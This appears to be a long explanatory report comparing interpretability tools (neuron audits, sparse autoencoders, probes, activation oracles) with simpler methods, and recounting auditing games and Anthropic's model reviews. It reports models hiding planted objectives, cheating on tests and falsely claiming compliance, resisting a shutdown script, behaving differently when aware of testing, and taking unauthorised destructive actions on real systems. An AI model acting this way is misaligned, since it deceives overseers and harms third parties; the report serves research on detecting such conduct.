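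The comparison with biology supports partial understanding better than it supports the brain scan. Drug companies often know which molecule a new drug acts on, but regulators still require clinical trials, the medical equivalent of behavioural tests, because knowing the mechanism is not enough to predict what the drug will do to a patient. If interpretability turns out like biology, it will produce many useful findings over decades but will rarely allow anyone to skip behavioural tests. Someone who holds the normal-technology view could be content with that, but it would be much less reassuring to someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 and hopes for assurance that tests can't give.

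### The case that neurons were readable all along

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly, without first untangling them with an SAE. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and earlier studied InceptionV1 with Olah, helped make polysemantic neurons famous and now says he misread them. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

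Cammarata's best-known example is an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape that the two share. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

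The experiments on InceptionV1 are stronger evidence than a reinterpretation of one neuron. When researchers first studied the model, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100 percent of those neurons became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. The superposition hypothesis suggests that smaller networks should instead pack more unrelated things into each neuron.

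He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to things related to what it first detected as training continues. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The mixture looks arbitrary to anyone who sees only the final stage.

The claim that drew the most attention is about neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A neuron in such a model can take a strongly positive or strongly negative value, and the two can mean different things, so the audit treated each direction as a separate "pole". Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He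 calls the audits preliminary and says he found similar results in much larger models, including Kimi K3.

Whether a pole counts as having one job depends partly on how many weak activations the judge includes. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which might count as the same job or as several. It also depends on how broadly the judge defines "one thing", such as whether similar idioms in two languages count as one. The judge's tools also matter. Some of the Titanic neuron's responses looked unrelated until Cammarata realised that it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". His tool had missed this because it analysed only earlier words. When only strong activations were counted, about 97 percent of the poles in the small samples he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures. He attaches little importance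 to the exact score and kept a rough one partly because early reviewers felt lost without it.

### Why people disagreed about how much it showed

Early reactions ranged from euphoria to mild approval. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought people might remember the essay as "a major moment in scientific history" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*). Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, suggested it might mark one of the most important days in the history of deep learning. Another commentator said that much of the excitement came from OpenAI staff outside interpretability, while researchers in the field, including Gao, were calling the work fine.

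According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda, of Google DeepMind, said Cammarata's essay was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought that Cammarata defined a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of the examples still looked polysemantic. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that Potts considered the essay little more than a hunch. It also quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models.

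Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be right, just as a person can know the job of nearly every employee in a large company and still be unable to say how the company reached a particular decision. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million of these neurons, and so about 3.3 million poles. The 2 to 4 percent that nobody understands would be between 65,000 and 131,000 poles. Ten-word descriptions of all the poles would fill more than 300 long novels and still not explain how the neurons work together.

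Much of the excitement came from comparing the 90 percent with a figure of 1.7 percent from 2023. The earlier figure came from a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI. The project used GPT-4 to write explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL, then scored how well the explanations predicted the neurons' activations. Mowshowitz, who thinks the new work is solid but in some ways overstated, objects that the two figures measure different things. The 1.7 percent was the share of neurons whose explanations passed a threshold for accuracy, while the 90 percent is the share of poles that seem to have one main function. The two projects also used different models and tools.

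Measuring poles instead of neurons could make a large difference on its own. If 90 percent of poles have one main function, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then only 81 percent of neurons have one main function at each pole. Even in those neurons, the two functions may be unrelated.

Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, working with current AI tools, now finds one main meaning in about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, the same model that produced the 1.7 percent figure. Sampling error for 500 neurons is only about four percentage points either way, so it cannot explain the improvement, although part of it could still come from a more generous definition of success.

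A loose definition is a problem because a clever observer can find a theme in almost anything. Hyperdimensional, which is sympathetic to the essay, gives the hypothetical example of a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and warships. The list looks random until someone notices that Italy produces them all. This pattern may be a real discovery or a story invented to fit the list. One way to tell is to test the explanation on new examples. If the neuron also responds to Italian eyeglasses and not to German sports cars, the explanation has made a successful prediction.

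The essay also has a limited bearing on superposition, which is only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways in which neurons can be polysemantic without it. Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons, so features could still overlap outside the neurons that Cammarata examined. A language model also has attention, which moves information between words, and the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects these to need different tools from those used on neurons, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

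Goodfire stands to gain if customers believe that models are easier to understand than they thought. OpenAI is not a neutral judge either, since its leaders had reportedly discussed buying Goodfire that summer. These interests don't make the results wrong, but they do make independent checks more valuable.

### Tests of the claim

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper Goodfire published in November, studies a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each fragment of text through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in those blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. If the model's output depends mostly on a few strong activations at a time, people have much less to explain.

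The researchers then had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons and tested whether the descriptions could be used to make predictions. Given a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because text that activates a Colorado neuron is easier to tell from random text than from text that activates a Wyoming neuron. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced it with a simulation based only on its description. When the neuron was firing strongly, the simulation undid 73 percent of the recoverable damage. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion text fragments.

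These results partly answer the objection that the descriptions are made up afterwards. They also support a weaker claim than the title of Cammarata's essay does. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. One neuron is used mostly for Colorado but, rarely, for tornadoes. A rare use like this could matter a great deal to someone looking for hidden dangerous behaviour, but hardly at all to someone trying to reduce common errors.

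Work outside Goodfire supports some of this. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, because it responds to both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds the name "John". The result doesn't directly confirm the 90 percent figure, because a neuron could add one concept now and an unrelated one later. Shone and Dunlap also found that changing what a model says about a fact usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent something related to the fact. Their second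 post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), reports that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Larger models may be harder to explain even if each neuron is simple. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test of weak activations on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each fragment of text fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose with size in all four families of non-mixture models tested, though only 1.4-fold in one.

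According to the same post, Goodfire's headline figure depends on which neurons are counted. The test left alone one block of neurons that is always active. When inneratom-ai included that block, the share of active neurons the model kept rose from about 8 percent to about 18 percent. This was the group's first post on the forum, and it had no comments from other researchers when it appeared. Its test of the 90 percent claim is still to come.

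All of these tests measure how well people can name parts of a network or predict how one part will respond to new text, but not how well they can predict what a whole model will do in a new situation. Nanda's objection in Hindustan Times is about this gap. A neuron that recognises pointed objects might look harmless, yet form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A list of what each neuron does would not reveal that plan.

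In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata responds by proposing that researchers try to understand the whole network. Each neuron they understand narrows down what its neighbours could be doing, so the work should get easier as they go, as with a crossword. He thinks this may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about, such as deception, which is probably made up of smaller mechanisms that nobody has named. He hopes this could be most of what interpretability needs, but calls that idea highly speculative. Even if he is right, a funder would have to pay for a large part of the work before finding out whether the results could be used to predict anything that matters.

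## Controlled tests against simpler methods

A white-box tool can work well and still be a poor investment, because a cheaper method may work better. Researchers check this by testing the tool and a simpler method, called a baseline, on the same task. Suppose a detector built on a sparse autoencoder (SAE) catches 90 percent of harmful requests. If a linear probe catches 89 percent, the computing power used for the SAE has gained only one percentage point, and if the probe catches 99 percent, it has gained nothing. Several groups have published such comparisons since early 2025, and the simpler method has often performed better.

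### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one such test in March 2025. They trained detectors to tell whether a user's prompt to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, had a harmful purpose. They used 4,046 prompts for training and tested the detectors on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the test prompts contained jailbreaks absent from the training data. Others only looked dangerous, such as those that quoted a dangerous request but asked only for synonyms of its key words.

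The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples, and one that used about 20 features fitted them but did distinctly worse when the prompts changed. The researchers had expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because a linear probe can draw on every activation in a layer and so might learn accidental patterns in the training examples, while a detector restricted to a few SAE features should have to rely on the concept itself. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap with the linear probe. A linear probe also did worse when it used the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent.

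The SAE did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed those differences. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to detect brackets, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. But Smith and colleagues think they could have found the problem by simpler means, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that simple methods do about as well at finding such flaws.

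A tool that performs worse on average can still be worth having if it succeeds where others fail. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also tests whether this is true of SAE probes. They sometimes outperformed ordinary probes on individual datasets, but the researchers found no way to consistently improve on a set of ordinary probes by adding SAE probes to it.

These results are evidence against SAEs but not against white-box methods in general, since linear probes also read a model's activations. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well the probes worked and expect developers to find many uses for them as monitors that take little compute. Anyone with access to a model's activations and a few thousand labelled examples can train a probe. The success of probes is therefore a better argument for giving outsiders that access than for a large new research budget.

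### Making a model talk about a bridge

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests two uses of a model's internals, detecting a concept and changing what the model does. The benchmark covers two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In the detection task, a method has to recognise text about the concept. In the steering task, it has to make the model bring the concept into its answer to an unrelated request.

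A steered model that answers every question by babbling about bridges is useless, so the scoring penalises it. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the request and how fluent it is. The benchmark combines the ratings with a harmonic mean:

score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero.

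Written instructions to the model beat every other method at steering, and fine-tuning (extra training on examples) came second. White-box methods did best at detection. One of the best was the difference between average activations, which Anthropic also used to find its direction for "this is a test". SAEs were not competitive on either task. The competing methods needed examples of each concept, but Wu and colleagues had a language model write 144 examples per concept at less than $0.00006 each, or under a cent per concept.

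Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report that SAEs come close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, on the same steering benchmark if a supervised procedure selects and labels the features. This suggests that SAEs' poor earlier result was partly due to badly chosen or badly labeled features. However, the main attraction of an SAE is that it needs no list of concepts in advance, and a supervised procedure gives up much of that advantage. Even if SAEs nearly matched fine-tuning, they would still rank below a written instruction in the original comparison.

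### A game with four teams

Probes and instructions both require someone to know what to look for. Tools that can search without a specified target should be most useful when an auditor suspects that a model is hiding something but doesn't know what. Researchers test these tools with auditing games like the one Olah's team played, in which one group plants a behaviour and another tries to find it.

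The exercise Amodei cited as evidence of progress was a game of this kind. Samuel Marks and colleagues published it in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores from the system that grades its answers during training, even by exploiting that system's errors, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

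The three successful teams had the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies. The game therefore cannot show whether access to the weights or to the data mattered. Finding out would require one team with only the weights and another with only the data.

There is some evidence that access to the training data explains much of the auditors' success. Marks and colleagues found that semantic search of the training data, which needs no access to activations, was a good baseline for the SAE. The model had learned about the scoring system's errors from documents the researchers wrote, so a good search of the data could find those documents. The SAE helped to extract the hidden goal, but the game is weak evidence that it was necessary. The apparent reliance on training data matters to outside auditors because a company could give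 them a model's weights and withhold the data.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites another 2025 game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models trained to deliberately underperform on tests.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent that can start afresh each time. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with sample conversations that displayed it or with 40,000 invented documents that described it. They also used a weaker and a stronger method of training the models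 not to confess.

The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (fragments of text), it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. It made 16 attempts on each model with each tool, or 896 attempts per tool.

The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with chat alone and 58.0 percent with the best tool, which was a black-box one. This tool drops the usual chat format and has the model under investigation continue many different passages of raw text, written by a second language model. A model that learned its behaviour from documents may then produce another document of the same kind. The next two tools also used a second model to write varied inputs. One had the model under investigation write the user's side of a conversation (53.2 percent), and the other chose the first words of the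 model's reply (51.6 percent). These three tools did no better than chat when the agent had to write the inputs itself, so the gain came from automating the search.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried five white-box tools: an SAE, an activation oracle (a model that describes activations in words), two kinds of steering, and a method that converts activations midway through the network into the words they make more likely. The table gives the average change in the success rate, in percentage points, when the agent had one of these tools as well as chat.

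| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Weaker training against confession | Stronger training against confession |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Sample conversations | About 0 | −3.8 |

The average change across all four groups is close to zero, in large part because of one tool, which steers models towards honesty. This tool lowered the overall success rate to 22.3 percent because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent followed the false leads. The other four tools must therefore have improved on chat by about three points on average, compared with 16 to 22.5 points for the three best black-box tools.

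The averages hide differences between the planted behaviours. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user brought up specific legislation. In one version, the agent found this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, eight with the SAE, which displayed features related to AI governance, 14 with the activation oracle, and 15 with each of two black-box tools. Other models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. No white-box tool helped the agent find this behaviour, but the tool that had the model write the user's messages helped because the model invented users who claimed to work there.

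The agent also failed to use good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues say agents may use such evidence better as they become more capable. If so, existing white-box tools could become more valuable without new interpretability research, which would weaken the case for paying to develop more of them now.

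A success rate of 58 percent is also less impressive than it sounds, because all 56 models had a behaviour to find and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. The benchmark does not measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model. A developer deciding whether to delay a release needs to know that rate as well as the success rate.

### Asking a second model

The activation oracle did comparatively well in that benchmark, and it is one of the few recent white-box tools with published error rates on several tasks. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made their oracles by further training a copy of a language model. To use an oracle, a researcher runs the model under study on a prompt, records its activations, and writes a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" with placeholder characters in front. The researcher then adds the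 recorded activations to the oracle's own at the placeholder positions, and the oracle answers in English.

It learns to do this from about a million examples with known answers. These include questions about instructions that the first model received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the passage that the activations came from. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the training takes only 90 hours on one high-end chip. Anthropic's activation verbalizer does a similar job.

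Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that had learned facts or secrets absent from the prompt.

| What the oracle had to recover | Oracle's error rate | Error rate of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A word that the model hints at but never states | 79% | 96% (best earlier white-box method) |
| A coded instruction that the model follows in secret | 41% | 48% (best earlier white-box method) |
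| A fact about an invented person (open models) | About 86% | About 95% (the same method without the extra training) |

On the third task, an oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 did better but was still wrong 65 percent of the time.

Black-box methods were harder to beat. The oracle matched or exceeded the best of them on two of three secret-keeping tasks. The most successful black-box method had the model finish a user's message that began "The secret is…". The models that had learned facts about invented people answered correctly more than 80 percent of the time when asked directly. The third row therefore shows that activations contain some of this knowledge, but an oracle isn't needed to get it.

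The oracles always give an answer, even when they have little evidence for it, because Karvonen and colleagues did not train them to express uncertainty. A tool that is right one time in five may be very helpful to an auditor who can check each answer, but a company could not use it to certify that a model is safe.

An oracle may get some answers right by reconstructing the original text from the activations and answering from that text, as any black-box reader could, rather than by reading the model's thoughts. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that this makes oracles hard to evaluate. It proposes several changes to their training, including better example conversations and activations from several layers at once, but predicts that the largest gains will come from a better basic training task, which nobody has yet found.

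### Google DeepMind changes direction

The Google DeepMind team changed its approach in response to results like those for SAEs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team explained that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering and would work on problems with measurable payoffs. It gave three reasons: ambitious work had made disappointing progress, most existing techniques struggle with large models that reason at length, and models now misbehave in ways worth studying directly.

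Under the new approach, a project starts from a goal that matters for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence, such as preventing models from acting differently in tests. The researchers then choose a proxy task that they can measure today and that should track the goal. In this example, they could take a current model that behaves better when it recognises a test and try to remove the difference. They begin with the simplest methods, including prompting the model and reading its written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail.

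The team wants such tasks because of its own experience with SAEs. It spent much of 2024 working on them, judging each SAE by how closely it reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a slightly smaller error would make possible. The team learned much more from tests like the one on harmful requests. It still thinks SAEs are good at finding things that nobody was looking for, but it advises researchers who already know what they want to study to build a dataset for it.

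Sometimes reading a model's written reasoning is enough, and researchers don't need to examine its internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's models, disabled a script that was about to shut it down, researchers read its reasoning and found confusion about whether it should finish its task first. They changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, and the model always complied.

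Internals were more useful when Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, before its release, to be less aware of being tested. Test scenarios realistic enough to have the same effect are hard to write. Even there, the best method was to steer with a direction calculated from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did not beat it.

Google DeepMind calls ambitious research one bet among several and does not argue that it should stop, but says the next researcher to join the field would probably achieve more on practical tasks. The team assumes that its priority is the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence and that research should pay off within about ten years, but it says it would follow roughly the same approach with different goals. Someone with the normal-technology view could keep the method and choose other tasks, such as finding errors in hospital software.

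The team says its new programme is not mechanistic interpretability, because it is broader and includes black-box work whenever that is the better choice. A grant to such a team may therefore go largely to research not usually called interpretability.

### The case for trying to understand everything

Nanda, who leads the team, had come to think the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead", as Robert Wiblin put it when introducing an interview with him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Hundreds of people worked in the field by then. Leo Gao, whose earlier test with GPT-4 measured what a large dictionary misses, replied in December 2025 with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*.

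Gao compares black-box testing to print debugging, in which a programmer makes the program print a few values, guesses what went wrong and tries again. A debugger lets the programmer stop the program and look at everything, which often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. He thinks fully understanding a model would do the same for questions that its behaviour cannot settle, such as whether it is scheming. He also argues that future systems will probably be very different from today's, and that someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

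He also disputes that ambitious work lacks good measures of progress. One measure is to replace activations with what the explanations predict, as Tigges and colleagues later did for single neurons. Every existing method now scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use weaker ones and can make them harder as methods improve.

His evidence of progress comes from networks designed to be readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set most of a network's weights to zero during training, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They removed everything a simple task did not need. A 2022 circuit for a task of roughly similar complexity had over 1,500 channels, 64 in each of more than two dozen attention heads. The new circuits have about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand one in a day.

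This is a large improvement, but the researchers had to build new, small models to get it. Gao acknowledges that the approach cannot itself scale to the best models, and that neurons chosen at random from these networks are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits. He hopes that fully understanding a small model would show researchers how to understand the next size up. Google DeepMind sees no sign that inherently interpretable models will become efficient enough to use at the frontier.

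One commenter on Gao's post doubted that the goal is attainable even in principle, because answering one question about a network with certainty requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network would change the answer, which requires understanding all of it. Another commenter shared Yudkowsky's worry about training a model against a detector, and defended the goal because a full understanding might let developers fix the cause of a problem instead of training against the detector.

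*the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also objects to the tests themselves. It argues that interpretability takes the extra work of looking inside a model and then has to compete with methods that skip this work. The projects that continue are then those that beat a baseline, whether or not they helped anyone understand the model. A funder who wants a working detector this year ought to count that extra work against interpretability. The objection is stronger if understanding would be useful only later, on problems that today's baselines cannot solve. A funder with the transformative view has the most to gain from that understanding, but also expects to have the least time to wait for it.

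### Problems that nobody planted

Much of this disagreement depends on whether understanding how models work makes them safer, a question Barez and colleagues set out to answer. They consider behavioural safety measures too weak against failures such as a model pretending to be aligned. But they also think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that other methods handle badly.

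The comparisons above measure whether a tool detects a concept, changes an answer or finds a secret. They do not show whether it makes a system safer, because that happens only if somebody acts on the finding and the correction works. Researchers could test this directly by giving two teams the same model and budget, letting only one use mechanistic tools, and counting the faults that remain after both have finished.

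Tests on planted behaviours also may not show how well a tool would find faults that arise by themselves. Researchers can score these tests because they know what they planted. But Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of its representations. A fault that develops over months of ordinary training may be more spread out, so white-box tools could do worse on real models than in the tests. Karvonen and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by mixing ordinary conversations into the training of some of their models, but they still describe their benchmarks as simplified and narrow.

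Black-box tools may also have benefited from the behaviours being planted. The best one in *AuditBench* did especially well on models that had learned their behaviour from 40,000 documents describing it, and faults unknown to the developer would not be taught this way. The tests might underestimate white-box tools if real models learn to deceive more skilfully than these did. A model that controls its answers well could still leave traces in its activations, though nobody has shown that it would.

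Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of planted behaviour most resembles the faults of future models, and they recommend testing tools on many kinds. The hardest models in their set had learned from sample conversations and received the stronger training against confession. On these models, no tool of either kind improved the agent's results over plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve tools made them worse.

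## Use on frontier models before release and after incidents

Commercial models have no deliberately planted secrets for investigators to find, so white-box tools used on them have to be judged by whether they change a decision, such as whether to trust a set of test results, what to retrain, or how to explain an accident. Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic, which has used these tools to review Claude models before release and to investigate them after serious incidents.

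### How far to trust a well-behaved model

Claude Mythos Preview did well in Anthropic's behavioural tests in April 2026, but in 28.7 percent of the test conversations it had some awareness of being tested that it didn't put in writing. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the system card, suggests that the model's behaviour in the other 71 percent is a more reliable signal. This is reasonable only if the activation verbalizer, which was used to detect the awareness, seldom misses it. We also don't know how the model would have behaved in the flagged conversations if it had thought they were real.

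Anthropic tried to find out by weakening the representation and running the tests again:

1. From paired prompts, as for a linear probe, the researchers calculated directions for three concepts: an agent recognising a test, somebody monitoring an agent's outputs, and an agent behaving differently when observed.
2. They looked for the greatest strength at which they could subtract a direction without making the model's answers degenerate. It was about a tenth of the length of a typical activation.
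3. They made control directions from sentences with no bearing on safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.
4. They put the model through automated behavioural tests with and without each change, and a grader scored its conduct.

The second step has only a mild effect in the three-neuron example from the start of this account. With a test-awareness direction of (0.8, 0, 0.4), activations of (0.7, 0.9, 0.3) scored 0.68. Those activations have a length of about 1.18, and a researcher would push them back along the direction by a tenth of that length, to about (0.59, 0.9, 0.25). The score falls only to 0.57, while the input that did not suggest a test scored 0.16. In a real model the shifts add up over many layers, but the experiment still measures how the model behaves when its test-awareness signal is weaker, which may differ from how it behaves when the signal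 is absent.

The altered model helped more with harmful requests and scored slightly higher for unprompted deception, though no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Anthropic could therefore conclude that test awareness had made the model look somewhat better at refusing misuse than it was, and that the model probably wasn't hiding severe deception. The evidence is weaker because the researchers used an early version of the model and slightly different scenarios.

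Counting suspicious conversations could not have supported that conclusion, because a model's awareness that it is being tested can bias the results in either direction. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about what an evaluator wants. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

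The white-box work improved the assessment of Mythos Preview but, as far as the public record shows, did not change the decision about whether to release it. Anthropic initially withheld the model from the public because the model could find serious flaws in widely used software, as Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos*. Behavioural tests can reveal that ability.

Other uses in the same review were closer to day-to-day decisions. According to jc-aiwiki, an online wiki, Anthropic waited 24 hours before letting the first usable version work as an agent on internal tools, while staff from its alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick checks. *White-Box Interpretability*, another summary of the card, describes an automated system that flagged training transcripts with unusually strong internal readings.

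In one training episode, Mythos Preview used macros despite instructions not to, and added a line to its program declaring that it had used none. The verbalizer described the line as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". Anyone who read the program could have spotted the false declaration, so what the verbalizer added was a suggested motive. Anthropic did not test whether the model's apparent awareness of a grader affected its behavior.

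Representations of emotion may be more useful as an early warning. When Mythos Preview failed a task repeatedly, a representation of desperation grew stronger, and it weakened after the model cheated on the test. A signal that rises before misconduct gives a developer time to step in. Acting on the signal is harder, because emotions affected the model in unexpected ways. *White-Box Interpretability* reports that strengthening positive emotions led to more destructive actions, while strengthening negative ones led to fewer.

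### What the review of Mythos 5 missed

Two months later, Anthropic rated Claude Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's, slightly worse than Mythos Preview's and better than that of every other earlier Claude model. But the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and white-box analysis indicated that it internally represented these actions as transgressions while taking them.

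Mythos 5 was also the model in the most serious of four incidents that Anthropic found in its records that summer. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside company. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open, and the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic admits that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

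The auditors had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Probes and verbalizers read activations, which exist only for inputs someone has run, so these tools could not have shown what the model would do in a situation the tests left out. Full reverse-engineering would not have this limit, but nobody has achieved it.

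Once Anthropic built the kind of exercises missing from the original review, counting the models' actions was enough to set Mythos 5 apart. It took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than an ordinary test would give, because the automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Even so, better scenarios would probably have improved the original review more than better white-box tools.

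### Did the model know that the targets were real?

During the incident, Mythos 5 kept writing that everything around it was simulated. The investigators wanted to know whether this was an honest mistake. If it was, the exercise was mainly at fault, and future exercises needed to be properly isolated. If the model had doubts and set them aside, its training was partly at fault.

In July, after a review of 141,006 test runs, Anthropic first described the incidents mostly as operational failures. Mowshowitz recalls in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company also told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a statement it later walked back. By September, Anthropic regretted making such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model had written.

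Most of the evidence for this change came from black-box experiments. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action in isolation. The copies classified 79 percent of these results as coming from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled only about 1 percent that way in its reasoning.

The researchers also replayed the point just before the model committed to its most harmful plan, adding signs that its surroundings were real. The share of replays in which it wrote that they might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside its exercise stayed at about 45 percent. It abandoned its original route only when the results included an explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22 percent of replays, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

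These experiments showed that the model's reading of the evidence was biased and that ordinary signs of reality did not stop it. They could not show whether the model represented the targets as real while writing that they were simulated, so the investigators used two white-box tools to examine this. A natural language autoencoder describes activations in paragraphs of English, whereas the activation verbalizer uses shorter phrases. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word, such as "perhaps". The table shows what they found in Mythos 5 and in an unreleased research model involved in another of the incidents.

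| Internal signal | How often it appeared | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5: words of uncertainty, while the text called the environment simulated | 11.6% of positions | 8.2% in matched text |
| Mythos 5: "this is real", during actions where the text called the environment simulated | 44 of 234 actions (19%) | None given |
| Mythos 5: signs of rationalising, in answers that called its actions harmless | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) | None given |
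| Research model: signs of rationalising, in answers that rejected attacks on real targets but carried on with the task | 10 of 210 answers (5%) | No reliable signal in answers where it accepted that the targets were real and stopped |

These signals all suggest a gap between what the models wrote and what they represented, but each is weak. If the two kinds of text in the first row are equally common, a position with raised uncertainty has a 59 percent chance of coming from text that calls the environment simulated (11.6 ÷ (11.6 + 8.2)), only slightly better than the 50 percent expected by chance. The 19 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool would produce "this is real" in an exercise that was in fact simulated.

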